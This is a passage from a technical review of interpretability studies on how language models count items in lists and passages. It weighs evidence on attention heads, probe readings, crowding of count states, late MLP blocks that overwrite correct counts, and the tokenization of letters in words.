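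Shifting the item states changed the answer in three of six models on the same kind of list, so how the count reaches the answer depends partly on the model. In the Gemma 4 family, the 26B model seems to continue counting from the last items in a list, while the smaller E4B model relies partly on gathering heads when the records are scattered. The two models differ in size, so this is only weak support for an effect of format. A better test would run the swap, the shift and the head ablation on one model with both lists and scattered records.

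The effect of length is harder to judge. Hasani and colleagues used at most nine items and Shan and colleagues at most ten records, so a large difference in counts can't explain their disagreement. Dai and Fan shifted lists at 35 to 90% of each model's capacity, so their results are the better guide to longer counts. The order of the prompt may matter as much as length. The largest-count rule has good support only when the question comes first. Shan and colleagues put the question last in their scattered-record passages, although their prompts also announced the task at the start.

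Whichever route a model uses, it can attend to the items and still miscount them. Venkatesh compared five small models' attention over lists of repeated words, which they miscounted, with their attention over lists of different words. The average entropy of attention over the list was 2.04 to 2.17 for repeated words and 2.01 to 2.13 for different ones; ten equal weights would give 2.30. The models therefore spread their attention about as evenly over both kinds of list, and Venkatesh traces the errors to a late MLP block that overwrites the count. However, these averages cover all layers, so they could hide a change in the few heads that gather the items.

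The start token got the largest single attention weight at every layer in all five models. These models could therefore use it as a reference for turning attention into a count, as some small trained transformers do. But large models often give the start token a lot of attention on tasks that involve no counting, so the weight alone doesn't show that they use it this way.

### Why some linear edits work and others fail

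The edits that failed pushed the model's state along a probe's direction. Shan and colleagues fitted the probe to passages with ten records, but neither model answered any of the ten held-out passages of that size correctly. They therefore tested the edit on three-record passages, using ten for each model that it had answered correctly, and pushed the state at every token of the last record by one standard deviation. Gemma's answer never changed. Pushing toward a higher count changed Qwen's answer seven times at layers 19 and 21, but six of those changes were from 3 down to 2. Pushes in random directions also made Qwen count too few, so the push probably disrupted its processing in general.

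Editing the last record should also fail if the model computes a fresh sum, because each record contributes one whether it looks like the third or the sixth. The same edit should work if the model picks the largest running index. The failure therefore fits the gathering account, but it would also occur if the model didn't use the probe direction.

Dai and Fan's test at the final token had a better chance of showing an effect, but they still found none in any model except gpt-oss-120b. At the last layer of one model, they moved the state along the probe's direction by the equivalent of twenty items, 57% of the distance between two real count states, and the answer stayed the same. In gpt-oss-120b, extreme edits at the last two tested layers changed the answer, but to one fixed number instead of the intended one.

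The successful edits, including the difference vectors that Hasani and colleagues added to items, changed much more of the state. Dai and Fan's successful shift covered several directions that together accounted for 64 to 99.9% of the variation among item states. The model may read the count from directions that the probe doesn't use, but an edit this large also changes whatever marks an item's place in the text.

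Results still conflict on how deep into the model the items affect the answer. Adding the difference vectors in layers 21 to 26 of Qwen2.5's 28 changed the answer, but in most of the other models the items had lost their influence well before those layers. Shan and colleagues found little effect after about two thirds of Qwen3-8B's layers. Qwen2.5 may use information from the items unusually late, or adding the vector in six consecutive layers may produce an effect that a single edit would not.

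Edits also stop working when lists exceed a model's capacity. For prompts between 1 and 1.25 times that capacity, each item of shift moved the answer by at most 0.1 items, even in the three models that had responded on shorter lists. In Gemma 4 26B, a random shift of the same size moved the answer strongly on these longer lists, so the item states still affected the answer, but no longer through the part that tracks the count.

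## Why large counts become hard to tell apart

Once a list exceeds a model's capacity, changing the model's internal count at the list's items hardly changes its answer. This may be because the network stores large counts less distinctly than small ones, so its states for 48 and 49 items are more alike than those for 3 and 4. Several groups have measured this crowding, but it is less clear whether it begins suddenly enough to explain how models fail.

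### Small counts become readable in earlier layers

CountScope normally overwrites the placeholder's state at every layer. In one experiment, Hasani and colleagues copied an item's states into the placeholder only up to a chosen layer and let the remaining layers process it normally. Those layers have no access to the original list, so any number they produce must come from what the item's state contained at the chosen layer. With a list of nine items in Qwen2.5 7B, small numbers became readable from about layer 5 of 28 and larger ones later, up to about layer 16. The probabilities for each number are scaled to that number's own maximum, so they show when a number becomes readable but not how reliably it can be read.

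They also projected the item states onto the two directions in which they vary most. The states for small numbers separated in early layers, and those for larger numbers only in deeper ones. Larger numbers also lay closer together, in a pattern they call "logarithmic-like". On a logarithmic scale, the distance from 1 to 2 is the same as from 5 to 10, so neighbouring numbers get closer together as they grow.

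Hasani and colleagues conclude that a model needs higher layers to represent larger counts, so its ability to count grows with its depth. They suggest this may explain why models struggle with long lists.

### Depth does not set the limit

If the observed pace were constant, each additional number would take about 1.4 layers. Qwen2.5 7B would reach 17 or 18 by its last layer, and a model would need about 800 layers to count to 580, which Claude Opus 4.1 can do. Anthropic does not publish that model's depth, but the six open-weight models that Dai and Fan examined have between 24 and 80 layers.

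Those six models don't support the argument either. Llama 3.3 70B, the deepest, has 80 layers and a capacity of 28, while Gemma 4 26B has 30 layers and a capacity of 83. Across the six models, the number of layers has a rank correlation of about −0.2 with the number of dimensions that a model's count states span, which is a rough measure of how many counts the model handles. Six models are too few to rule out a weak benefit of depth, but depth clearly does not set the limit.

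A network also doesn't need a fixed number of layers for each item. If each layer combined the partial counts of two neighbouring groups, the largest possible count would double with every layer, and ten layers would be enough for 1,024 items. Qwen2.5's slow progress from 1 to 9 suggests that it doesn't work this way, but this is little evidence about other models.

The order in which CountScope reads the numbers may also reflect the tool. Dai and Fan fitted linear formulas to estimate the count from the state at the last token of the prompt, about a quarter, a half and three quarters of the way through each network and at the final layer. Rounded to whole numbers, the estimates were most accurate in the early layers, where they matched the true count in 69 to 96% of cases at lengths the model could handle. By the last layer, that share had fallen by 20 to 50 percentage points. Counts of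 several dozen can therefore be readable early in a network. CountScope is a harder test because the remaining layers have to turn the copied state into an answer, and they may only be able to do that with a state from a later layer.

### Neighbouring counts move closer together

Bai and Mehrotra, in *Count Me If You Can*, studied two models with about 30 billion parameters. They calculated the average state, or centroid, for each count and found that the centroids of neighbouring large counts were 3 to 6 times closer together than those of neighbouring small counts. The states for small counts formed clean, well-separated paths, while those for large counts spread over more dimensions and became unstable near the output. The count could still be read linearly from the states when the model's answer was wrong.

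Only an abstract of this work appears to be public, on the website of ICML, a large machine-learning conference. The site does not show whether the work belongs to the main programme or a workshop. The abstract omits the models and list lengths, so others cannot yet check the figures.

Bai and Mehrotra also report that suppressing parts of late MLP blocks raised accuracy on large counts by up to 20% without lowering it on small ones. Ait Hou and colleagues found that, on lists of different words, scaling the output of late MLP blocks repaired 20% of failures in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and 25% in a 14-billion-parameter one, but only about 5% in Gemma 27B. Late MLP blocks therefore can't be the general cause of the failures.

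How well a model can tell two counts apart depends on both the distance between their average states and how widely individual prompts scatter around each average. Shan and colleagues measured both at the answer position, using records spread through 10,000-token passages. For each pair of neighbouring counts, they calculated the relative noise by dividing the scatter along the line between the two average states by the distance between them. The relative noise was 7.9 times as high for counts of 8 to 10 as for counts of 1 to 3 in Qwen3-8B (95% interval 4.8 to 13.6), and 8.6 times as high in Gemma-4-E4B (4.4 to 14.7).

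Most of the increase came from the averages moving closer together. The distance between neighbouring averages fell to 6% of its earlier value in Qwen and 11% in Gemma, while the scatter fell to 65% in Qwen and rose to 125% in Gemma. Because the scatter grew little or not at all, these results fit poorly with the researchers' conjecture that heads pick up more noise as they gather more records.

Part of the scatter depends on what the model is counting. On new passages about cities, a classifier that matched each answer state to the nearest average got the count right 67% of the time for Qwen and 58% for Gemma. When the records were about flowers, it was right 50% of the time for Qwen and 43% for Gemma.

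Crowding near the output may be a result of miscounting instead of its cause. The state there largely determines the probability of each answer. If a model spreads its probability over 8, 9 and 10 in a similar way for all three lengths, for whatever reason, its states for these lengths must be similar. Shan and colleagues measured Gemma's states at layer 36 of 42, the last of the layers that contain most gathering heads, so those states may already reflect this spread. They measured Qwen's at layer 25 of 36, in the middle of the corresponding layers, where this is less certain. Crowding at the items would be better evidence of a cause, because it comes before the answer. Hasani and colleagues found it there, but in lists that Qwen2.5 usually counts correctly, so some crowding is compatible with exact counting.

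### Noise that grows in proportion to the count

How much crowding a model can tolerate depends on how it converts its internal estimate into a whole number. Shan and colleagues use a simple description of immediate answers. For a text with N items, the model's estimate is N plus a normally distributed error with standard deviation N · s, where s is the error at a single item. The model rounds the estimate, so its answer is right when the error is less than one half. The probability of a right answer is

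p(N) = 2Φ( 1 / (2Ns) ) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With s = 0.05, the standard deviation is 0.15 for three items, so an error of one half is more than three standard deviations away and almost never occurs. With ten items the standard deviation is exactly one half, and with twenty it is a whole item.

| Items (N) | Accuracy with s = 0.05 | Accuracy with s = 0.13 | Median accuracy of 12 model groups, 1,000-token passages |
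|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.9% | 80% | 100% |
| 10 | 68% | 30% | 30% |
| 20 | 38% | 15% | 0% |

Accuracy depends only on the size of the noise relative to the spacing between counts. The logarithms of N and N + 1 differ by about 1/N, so the same formula describes logarithmically spaced counts with constant noise and evenly spaced counts with noise that grows in proportion to N. The crowding that Hasani and colleagues saw at the items would produce roughly this accuracy curve.

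When people judge how many dots are in a picture without time to count them, the spread of their estimates grows in proportion to the number of dots, which psychologists call scalar variability. Shan and colleagues borrow from this research the assumption that noise grows in proportion to the count, and note that attention's averaging alone does not imply it. People can avoid this noise by counting the dots one at a time, but a model that answers immediately has no separate step for each item.

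One value of s was fitted for each passage length, using the median accuracy of the 12 model groups. The fit was tested by leaving out all results for one count at a time and predicting them from the rest. The formula explained 83% of the variation, with a typical error of 15 percentage points. For individual groups, it explained 42% to 84%, with a typical error of 14 to 28 points.

These errors are partly systematic. With s = 0.13, the formula matches the median accuracy of 30% at ten records, but it underestimates accuracy at three and overestimates it at twenty, so the real decline is steeper. Pooling the models does not explain this, because if every group followed the formula with its own s, the median would follow nearly the same kind of curve.

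Gemma 4 31B also produced a result that steadily growing noise cannot explain. With 20 records, it answered correctly in 0 of 30 trials at 5,000 tokens, 21 of 30 at 8,000 and 0 of 30 at 15,000. Shan and colleagues did not identify the cause. The model may favor the answer 20 only at some lengths, which would raise its score without better counting.

### What probes read beyond the limit

Dai and Fan fitted linear formulas to each model's final-token states on unbroken lists that it could count, then applied the formulas to lists up to 1.2 times its counting capacity. Within the fitted range, the formulas' output rises by one for each additional item.

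Beyond the limit, the reading at the earliest probed layer still rose by 0.32 to 0.51 per item in five of the six models. In gpt-oss-20b it rose by only 0.06 at that layer, but by 0.29 at the next probed layer. At the last layer, the reading fell in all six models, by 0.33 to 1.69 per item. At the two layers in between, both readings still rose in three models, by less than 0.4 per item, and at least one fell in the other three.

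Dai and Fan use the term "latent-space collapse" for a failure in which the early layers keep a weakened signal of the list's size, but the later layers no longer turn it into an exact answer. However, a formula fitted on short lists may fail on longer ones simply because the states follow a curve, and the count could remain distinct in a direction that the formula doesn't use. A useful control would be to fit the formula on the lower half of the range that a model counts correctly and apply it to the upper half. If the slope dropped there too, the drop beyond that range would do little to explain the failure.

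No formula gave the exact count for more than 11% of lists beyond the limit. This can be consistent with Bai and Mehrotra's finding that the count remains linearly readable when the answer is wrong. For counts spread evenly from 1 to 100, a formula with an R² of 0.99 still has a typical error of 2.9 items. If its errors are normally distributed, it gives the exact count about one time in seven.

The formulas were imprecise even where the models counted correctly. Typical errors ranged from 0.2 to 3.2 items and were two to six times larger at the last layer than at the earliest one. At most layers they exceeded half an item, which is too large to round reliably to the correct count. The models must therefore use a more precise form of the count than these formulas capture, so a probe's noise is not a measure of the noise that limits the model.

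### Can gradual crowding cause a sudden collapse?

If noise grows in proportion to the length of the list, accuracy falls from 80% to 20% only when the list becomes about five times as long. For Claude Fable 5, that drop would run from about 167 to 844 items, but the measured drop happened over only about 30 items.

The drop is steeper if the noise grows faster than the count. If the noise, measured in items, grows as a power of N, the eightfold rise that Shan and colleagues measured corresponds to a power of about 1.45. A head that encodes the count in the start token's share of attention would give a power of 2 if the noise in that share were constant, because the gap between the shares for neighbouring counts shrinks roughly as the inverse square of the count. The first three rows of the table start from the power, and the other four start from the drops that Dai and Fan measured.

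| Case | Power of N | Growth in list length from 80% to 20% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional noise | 1 | 5.1-fold |
| Answer states for scattered records | about 1.45 | 3.1-fold |
| Start-token share with constant noise | 2 | 2.2-fold |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.4 | 1.44-fold |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8.5 | 1.21-fold |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 | 1.10-fold |
| GPT-5 | 18 | 1.09-fold |

No known form of gradual crowding is nearly as steep as a seventeenth power. Independent errors do not explain the drop either, because a small, fixed chance of error at each item would spread it over a sevenfold increase in length. Some of these models also reason in writing before they answer, so part of their drop in accuracy may happen in the reasoning text, which the noise formula does not describe. Crowding is a more plausible explanation for scattered records, where accuracy falls over a wider range.

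Crowding could still explain the collapse if it set in suddenly. A fivefold loss of spacing is within the range that Bai and Mehrotra report. They describe the change as a transition, but they don't say in their abstract how many items the transition spans. The drop in slope that Dai and Fan found just past capacity could be another sign of sudden crowding, if it still appears with the control described above.

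Dai and Fan, in *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, an earlier version of the same study, suggested instead that a model has a finite set of internal states that it uses like fingers, and that it starts guessing when they run out. Accuracy would then drop sharply at the limit. But the same model can have a capacity of 89 with commas and 19 with section signs, so the number of states would have to depend on the separator. A fixed number of states also fits poorly with an early signal that keeps rising beyond the limit.

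A model might also fail when it converts an approximate quantity into digits. Dai and Fan trained a classifier to read the last digit of the count from the model's internal state. In the earliest layers they probed, it gave a neighbouring digit in 27 to 79% of cases, as one would expect if the state held a smooth quantity. These errors became rarer in the second half of the network, where the last digit was readable in 61 to 85% of cases in three of the models and in 33 to 42% in the two gpt-oss models, compared with at most 22% for shuffled labels. This conversion could work reliably up to some length and then break down. So far the evidence is only correlational, because changing the digit or periodic patterns in the state did not change the answers as intended, except for the digit directions at Gemma 4 26B's last layer.

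Dai and Fan tested whether models miscount long lists because the stored count grows too large. In lists too long for a model to count correctly, they compressed the running counts at the items so that the last item carried the largest count the model could still handle. If the later layers failed only because the original count was too large, the model should then have answered with the compressed count. Gemma 4 26B did, but the other five models did not. The result is hard to interpret for three of those five, because shifting their item states had not changed the answer on shorter lists either. The two gpt-oss models had responded to such shifts, so their result suggests that something other than the size of the count goes wrong.

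Crowding also does not explain all the errors. If neighbouring counts blur together, a model should mostly give answers close to the right one, and many errors just past the limit are off by one to five items. But blurring does not explain why Gemini 3.7 Flash is often exactly 100 short. Ait Hou and colleagues also found that some Qwen and Gemma models fail much more often on lists with an odd number of entries than on lists with an even number, which blurring does not explain because a list of 15 entries is no more crowded than one of 16.

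## Models that encode the right count and print a wrong one

A model that miscounts lists of 11 and 13 items but not lists of 12 and 14 may have the right count internally and lose it while producing the answer. Three studies from 2026 make this argument. Venkatesh examined small models that give the same wrong answer for many list lengths. Ait Hou and colleagues compared the errors of seven larger models. Garcia, in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, compared the direction that encodes the count with the vectors that produce digits. In all three studies, linear probes recovered the right count from models that answered wrongly, and *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) reports the same for letters inside words. The argument holds only if the model could have used the count that the probes recovered.

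### Fixed wrong answers in small models

Venkatesh tested five models on the word "apple" repeated ten times with spaces between, and three miscounted. Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 8, and Llama-3.2-3B answered 14. Up to a point, the wrong answers stay the same as the list grows. Llama-3.2-3B keeps answering 14 until the list reaches 35 to 40 words, then answers with numbers above 40.

Small changes to the prompt can remove the error. Llama-3.2-3B answered correctly for two of five wordings of the request, 8 for two others, and 14 for the original. Putting commas, line breaks or vertical bars between the words also corrected this model, but none of them helped Llama-3.2-1B. The smaller model answered 8 for ten copies of "cat", "the" or "X", but 10 for ten copies of the digit 1 or 0. In the main results, Qwen2.5-1.5B counts correctly with commas, which contradicts an appendix reporting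 that no separator helps it.

Venkatesh used the logit lens to follow the top-ranked number through the layers. In Llama-3.2-1B, the MLP block in layer 14 of 16 changed it from 12 to 8, where it stayed. In Llama-3.2-3B, an MLP block put 14 first in layer 22 of 28, 10 replaced it in layer 24, and the block in layer 26 put 14 first again. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the top-ranked number settled at 8 in layer 24 of 28. Venkatesh concludes that a block 85 to 93% of the way through the network overwrites the correct count with a fixed wrong answer.

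The trace for Llama-3.2-1B doesn't support this, because the number this block overwrote was 12, which is also wrong. Before the block, 12 ranked first for every length Venkatesh traced, from 7 to 15 words. The block's input does vary with length, since the probe predicts the number of words from states in the same layer with an R² of 0.997. Venkatesh takes the constant 12 as a sign that the input is the same regardless of length, but the top-ranked number can stay the same while the input changes.

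Switching off this block never corrected a wrong answer. The model still answered 8 for lists of 9, 10 and 11 words, and it answered 7 for a list of 8 words, which it had previously counted correctly.

The results for Llama-3.2-3B are more favourable. Venkatesh removed the block in layer 26 in two ways, by setting its output to zero and by replacing that output with its average over lists of different words.

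| Words in the list | Top number before the block | Top number after the block | Answer with output set to zero | Answer with average output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | – | – | 8 | 8 |
| 9 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| 10 | 10 | 14 | 14 | 11 |
| 11 | 10 | 14 | 10 | 11 |
| 12 | 10 | 14 | 14 | 13 |
| 15 | – | – | 14 | 14 |

With the average output, the answers increase with the length of the list, and each is exact or off by one. This is the study's best evidence that information about the length is still present in the late layers and that one block keeps it out of the answer. The average may add its own bias, since the model answers 11 for ten different words. The study also has only one prompt per length. The number before the block is 10 for lists of 10, 11 and 12, so it is correct only for the list of 10.

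Venkatesh finds a similar failure in Qwen2.5-3B, which answers 10 when counting the apples among nine apples and a banana. In 10 of its 36 layers, the banana gets two to four times as much attention as an apple. This shows that the model treats the banana differently, but not that it has computed a count of 9.

### Even answers to odd lists

Ait Hou and colleagues gave seven models the same 1,300 prompts, each asking how many items are inside a pair of brackets. The lists had 3 to 15 entries separated by spaces. Each list used one of five kinds of entry: common English words, rare English words, nouns from one other language, nouns from several languages, or random strings of letters and digits. There were 20 lists for each combination of length and kind.

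On lists of common words, Qwen2.5 32B counted every list of ten correctly but only 5% of lists of eleven, for which it usually answered 12. Its accuracy was 75% at 12, 25% at 13, 85% at 14 and 0% at 15. The table gives the results for all seven models. The third column is accuracy at lengths 10, 12 and 14 minus accuracy at 11, 13 and 15, across all five kinds of list, in percentage points. R1-Distill is a Qwen 32B model that DeepSeek trained on the output of its reasoning model R1.

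| Model | Accuracy, common words | Accuracy, random strings | Even minus odd lengths | Wrong answers that are too low, common words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 70% | 92% | +40 | 46% |
| R1-Distill 32B | 45% | 70% | +39 | 92% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 58% | 77% | +36 | 75% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 38% | 46% | +24 | 94% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 86% | 93% | +10 | 11% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 30% | 45% | +5 | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 54% | −24 | 99% |

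OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, shows no reliable difference between odd and even lengths, and its wrong answers cluster on a few numbers such as 8, 9 and 11. Llama almost always answers too low. A classifier given 40 wrong answers from one of the seven models could identify the model 93% of the time.

Ait Hou and colleagues group Gemma 27B with the Qwen models because it does better on even lengths, but it seems to favour the number 10 specifically, while Qwen favours even numbers in general. Averaged over the five kinds of list, Gemma 27B was right 62% of the time at length 10, but only 13% at length 12 and 14% at length 14. Most of its advantage on even lengths therefore comes from length 10, and 10 is also its most common wrong answer. The smaller Gemma 2 9B does better on odd lengths because it gives the same mid-range number for most longer lists, and that number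 is sometimes right.

The wording of the prompt does not cause Qwen's odd-length errors. With three other phrasings of the question, the 32B model still had a gap of 80 to 92 points on common words. The gap was 47 points in the base model and grew to 77 points after instruction tuning (the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant). Ait Hou and colleagues found nothing in the training data that explains the preferred numbers.

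All seven models were 7 to 24 points more accurate at counting random strings than common words, even though tokenizers split the random strings into more pieces. In one of the lists, eleven common words came to 11 tokens, while eleven random strings came to 49. This runs against the popular explanation that models miscount because splitting words makes the items harder to identify. Random strings are also easier to tell apart, however, so splitting may still make counting harder, and its effect could be outweighed by other differences between the lists.

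In another test, one entry was a two-word phrase such as "new york", so the list had one more space-separated word than it had entries. At even lengths, Qwen 32B gave the number of entries 65 to 78% of the time and the number of words at most 12.5% of the time. At length 11, 85% of its answers were 12. Ait Hou and colleagues say that this matches neither count, but 12 is the number of words in the list. At odd lengths, the test therefore cannot distinguish counting words from a preference for even numbers.

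### Reversing a late block

Qwen writes numbers one digit at a time, and for a list of 11 items the error is in the second digit. When Ait Hou and colleagues supplied the first "1", Qwen 32B gave "2" a probability of 0.885 and the correct "1" only 0.111. They also applied the logit lens to odd-length lists that Qwen 14B, Qwen 32B and Gemma 27B had miscounted. The correct second digit scored higher in the middle layers, and the wrong one overtook it only in the late layers. This is stronger evidence than a probe score, because the logit lens uses the model's own output vectors and no labelled examples.

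To undo the late change, they multiplied the output of a single late MLP block by −0.5. In a first trial on eight failures of Qwen 32B, doing this at the best layer repaired six. They had picked that layer using the same eight cases, which inflates the result. When they chose the layer on half of all the odd-length failures and measured repairs on the other half, the repair rate fell to 20%. For Gemma 27B, the rate fell from about 69% on eight cases to 5.5% on all 112.

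In Qwen 32B, the repair also broke more answers (182) than it fixed (84). Varying the strength of one block's output raised accuracy on even lengths from 75.5% to 86.5% but lowered it on odd lengths from 65.3% to 58.1%. This suggests that the block influences which numbers the model tends to output, and that removing its effect isn't enough to recover the correct count.

Ait Hou and colleagues also added the difference between the average states for the right and the wrong count. This corrected up to 33% of odd-length failures in Qwen 32B, 43% in Qwen 14B and 28% in Gemma. But when they made a similar change on 40 lists that Gemma had counted correctly, its accuracy on them fell to 35%. Changing the state only so that the probe would read the right count had no effect, as in Dai and Fan's experiments at the final token.

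In *Decodability is Not Causality*, a probe for true and false statements also used only some of the same internal features as the model, Gemma 2 9B. Removing features that both used flipped up to 27% of the model's answers, compared with 6% for features that only the probe used and 1% for random features.

Judging by their scores at 12 and 14, Qwen and Gemma may get different results simply because they make different errors. Ait Hou and colleagues first thought that reversing a block works when wrong answers concentrate on a few neighbouring numbers, so they predicted that it would do almost nothing for Mistral Small 24B, whose wrong answers are more spread out. But it repaired 28% of that model's failures.

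### Count directions and digit vectors

Garcia offers a geometric explanation for the same kind of failure. A model scores the token "7" by taking the dot product of that token's row in the unembedding matrix with the final state. If the count varies along a direction at right angles to the digit rows, changing the count does not change the digits' scores. Garcia fitted probes to four models, among them Qwen3-8B, and measured the cosine between each probe's direction and the rows for number tokens. In Qwen3-8B, the cosine's absolute value was at most 0.032 in any layer, compared with about 0.013 for random directions. A probe for the token the model was about to predict reached 0.115, so some information lines up with the unembedding rows.

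Garcia suggests that this comes from training, because each digit's row adapts to the contexts where the digit usually appears, such as dates and numbered lists, and counting is rare among them. Further training on sums such as "3+4=7" left the cosine unchanged, while training on counting examples roughly tripled it.

However, the right angle does not explain why a model miscounts, because it is also present when the model counts correctly. On natural-language questions, such as how many dogs someone saw in a park, Qwen3-8B answered correctly 88.7% of the time, but the cosine was just as small, at 0.015. Dai and Fan's experiments at the answer position suggest that later layers can convert the stored form of a count into the printed one, so a right angle in an early layer doesn't prevent a correct answer.

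Garcia tried two repairs. The first retrained only the nine rows for the digits 1 to 9, a total of 36,864 parameters. The second trained 7.67 million parameters by applying LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to frozen weights, to the queries and values of the attention heads. The table gives accuracy for Qwen3-8B on passages that mention a number of cats.

| Change to the model | Choosing among the digits 1–9 | First token from the whole vocabulary | Free generation |
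|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7% | 0.0% | 7.2% |
| Nine digit rows retrained | 60.7% | 60.3% | 0.0% |
| LoRA on queries and values | 96.0% | 91.7% | 83.1% |

The LoRA figure for free generation comes from a mix of three tasks. On cats alone, three runs scored 94.5 to 97%.

The retrained rows' scores of 60.3% and 0.0% must come from different versions of the model. In free generation the model prints its top-ranked token, so a model that ranks the right digit first in 60.3% of cases would print it first just as often. Garcia trained one set of rows to beat the leading non-digit token, which gave the 60.3%, and another set only to rank the digits against each other, which gave the 0.0%. In a separate test, the model with the second set printed no digit within eight tokens. The gap between restricted and free generation therefore comes partly from how Garcia trained the rows.

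The unmodified model's scores in free generation also vary widely, from 0.1% to 38.8%, depending on the prompt and the number of tokens allowed. On the bare prompts, any digit had a probability of at most 1.5% as the next token, because the model tended to continue with something else, such as a space or a line of reasoning. Multiplying the digit rows by three, without changing their directions, raised accuracy over the whole vocabulary from 0% to 26.5%. Much of the failure therefore comes from the model not starting with a number, rather than from printing a wrong one.

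The repairs are weak evidence of what the unmodified model encodes. The nine rows act as a linear classifier on the final state, so retraining them amounts to fitting another probe and printing its result. The repairs gave the right answer at least 92% of the time for counts of 1 and 2, but only 31 to 40% of the time for counts of 5 to 7.

LoRA can teach a model a counting procedure it lacked. Garcia attributes LoRA's success to better routing by the attention heads, because training raised the correct digit from a rank of about 56,000 to first place, as measured by applying the output matrix to the last layer's state. But accuracy does not depend on the correct digit's rank in the way this explanation requires. When LoRA was applied to different parts of the model, changing only the MLP blocks gave 96% accuracy with the correct digit at rank 3,384, while changing queries and values gave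 63.5% with the digit at rank 9.

### A count or the length of the prompt

The claim that these models encode the right count relies mainly on the probes. In a list of identical words, however, a probe may be decoding the length of the prompt, a problem that also affects the counts decoded at the items. If the prompt has 30 tokens besides the list and each word is one token, subtracting 30 from the position of the last token gives the count, so a probe could reach an R² of 1 even if the model had not counted the words.

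Venkatesh's probes may have detected position rather than count, because the prompts differed only in how many times they repeated the word. In Llama-3.2-1B, the probe's R² was −0.17 before the first layer and above 0.99 after it. A strict running count needs one layer per item, so it cannot produce this result for lists of 15. Attention heads that gather all the items at once could produce it, but so could a single layer that recovers position with the help of a start token.

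Venkatesh notes that the probe was more accurate for repeated words, which Llama-3.2-1B miscounts, than for different words, which it counts correctly. A probe that reads length should show the same pattern, because different words add variation unrelated to length.

The models with higher probe scores are also not the ones that count correctly. At the last layer, the R² was 0.93 in Llama-3.2-3B, which miscounts, but only 0.86 and 0.84 in the two Qwen models that answer correctly. At layer 26 of Llama-3.2-3B, where Venkatesh places the overwriting, the R² was 0.95, which leaves a typical error of about 0.8 items for counts from 3 to 15. If the errors are normally distributed, rounding the probe's estimate would give the wrong number more than half the time, so the probe does not recover an exact count at that layer.

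Ait Hou and colleagues fitted their probes to the state at the answer position for 520 lists of common words. In the last layer, the probe's rounded output was right for 92 to 98% of the lists, while the models were right for 30 to 89%. The probe was still right for 85 to 96% of the lists that a model had miscounted. For Qwen 32B at length 11, the probe was right for 85% of lists and the model for 5%. A probe trained on shuffled labels scored about 7%, which shows that the original probes didn't just memorise noise.

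Shuffling the labels does not test whether the probe tracks the length of the prompt, however. In the example lists that Ait Hou and colleagues publish, each common word is one token, so length rises with the count, as it does in Venkatesh's prompts. The probe is also almost as accurate when Qwen 32B answers wrongly (85%) as when it answers correctly (95%), which would be expected if it tracks length. The paper's random strings offer a good test, since a probe fitted on common words should output 11 for eleven random strings if it tracks the count, and a much higher number if it tracks the length in tokens. Ait Hou and colleagues list a transfer test of this kind for Qwen 32B among their methods but give no result for it.

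Garcia has the best control for passage length. The cat passages combined six counts with four passage lengths, three amounts of distracting text about other animals and three ways of spacing the cats, so length alone cannot predict the count well. The probes still reached an R² of 0.997, and a probe at the last token of the prompt gave the exact number for 96% of new passages with one to nine cats. Garcia does not report how well the number of tokens predicts the count in these passages, so a small contribution from length is possible. *RepProbe* (2026), a benchmark for video models that count repeated actions, removed the effect of clip duration and found that its probe still tracked the count.

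Garcia's probes do not seem to find one general count, though. The probe directions for the cat passages and for natural-language questions had a cosine similarity of only 0.114, so the models encode the number differently in different formats. A probe that works in one format may be detecting something that exists only there.

### Readings outside the training range

Ait Hou and colleagues also fitted a probe to Qwen 32B on lists of 3 to 10 words and applied it to lists of 11 to 15. It predicted about 9.9 on average for each of these lengths and was never right. When they left out one length from 11 to 14 and trained on all the others, the probe was right on more than 70% of lists of the omitted length.

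The states for neighbouring lengths therefore lie in order, but not along one straight line that continues as the list grows. Either count or length could follow a curve, so this does not settle which one the probe detects. Barez and colleagues note that a low probe score can mean the probe is too simple, so the states for longer lists may still differ in a way this probe could not detect.

It does change what the high scores on wrong answers mean. To recognise a list of 11, the probe needs labelled examples of lists close to that length. The scores of 85 to 96% show that states for different lengths are distinguishable, but not that the network holds a finished number ready to print. To print the right number, the later layers would need to have learned the same mapping from states to numbers, and training may not have taught them that mapping for every length. The same applies to the other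 two studies, since Venkatesh tested each probe on one length left out of its training at a time, and Garcia tested on the same counts as in training.

Dai and Fan found that the count signal in six other models weakened beyond the models' counting capacity, and the same limitation may be the cause. Qwen 32B still counted most lists of 12 and 14 items correctly, but the probe's reading stayed near 10.

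### Which errors each account explains

Venkatesh's overwriting block is a plausible cause of the answer 14 in Llama-3.2-3B, at least for repeated words separated by spaces. It doesn't explain the answer 8 in Llama-3.2-1B. That model has a counting capacity of 2 in Dai and Fan's scan with commas, so it is unlikely to encode an exact count of ten.

A bias toward even numbers in the late layers explains why Qwen 14B and 32B make errors on odd-length inputs. The right digit leads in the middle layers and then falls behind. The same bias probably affects R1-Distill, which makes similar errors, but Ait Hou and colleagues did not test a repair on that model. For OLMo and Llama, which mostly answer too low, the only evidence that they encode the right count comes from the probe, and nobody has shown that a late block causes their errors.

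Garcia's digit vectors help explain why Qwen3-8B does not begin its answer with a digit on a bare prompt, but not why models that do answer with a number, such as those Venkatesh tested, give the wrong count.

None of the three studies probed lists of more than 20 items, so they offer no direct evidence about models that count correctly up to 100 or 300 items and then fail within a narrow range. Dai and Fan tested beyond the limit, but with probes fitted on shorter lists. Fitting new probes on lists just past a model's capacity, with padding so that prompt length does not reveal the count, would show whether the model still encodes the right count when it starts to fail.

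## Counting letters inside words

In 2024, many language models gave a wrong number when users asked how many r's "strawberry" contains. Unlike the apples in a list, the letters have no positions of their own. Fu, Ferrando and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?*, note that GPT-4o's tokenizer splits the word into "st", "raw" and "berry". The network therefore gets three vectors, none of which stands for an r. To answer 3, it first has to recall that "st" contains no r, "raw" one and "berry" two, which it doesn't need to do for a list of apples. It then has to add these numbers and bring the sum to the answer position.

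### Learning which letters a token contains

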